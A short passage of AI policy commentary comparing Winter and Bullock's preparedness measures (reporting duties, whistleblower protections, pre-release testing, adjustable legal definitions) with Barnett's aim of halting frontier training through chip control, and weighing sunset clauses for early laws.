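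Winter and Bullock recommend several of the same measures as Barnett, including reporting duties, whistleblower protections and information sharing between governments. They disagree more about the purpose of preparing. Winter and Bullock assume that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, and want governments to be ready for many possible outcomes. Barnett wants governments to be able to stop frontier training altogether, which requires much closer control of chips.

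Winter and Bullock say their measures would place negligible burdens on companies. That is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for mandatory testing before release, which is also on their list. Letting a regulator update legal definitions quickly would help with outdated thresholds, though companies could reasonably fear that the regulator would use this power to widen the rules.

Legislators could instead give an early law an expiry date. That would limit the damage if the law were badly designed, but its supporters would have to get it passed again, and its opponents could end it just by blocking the renewal.
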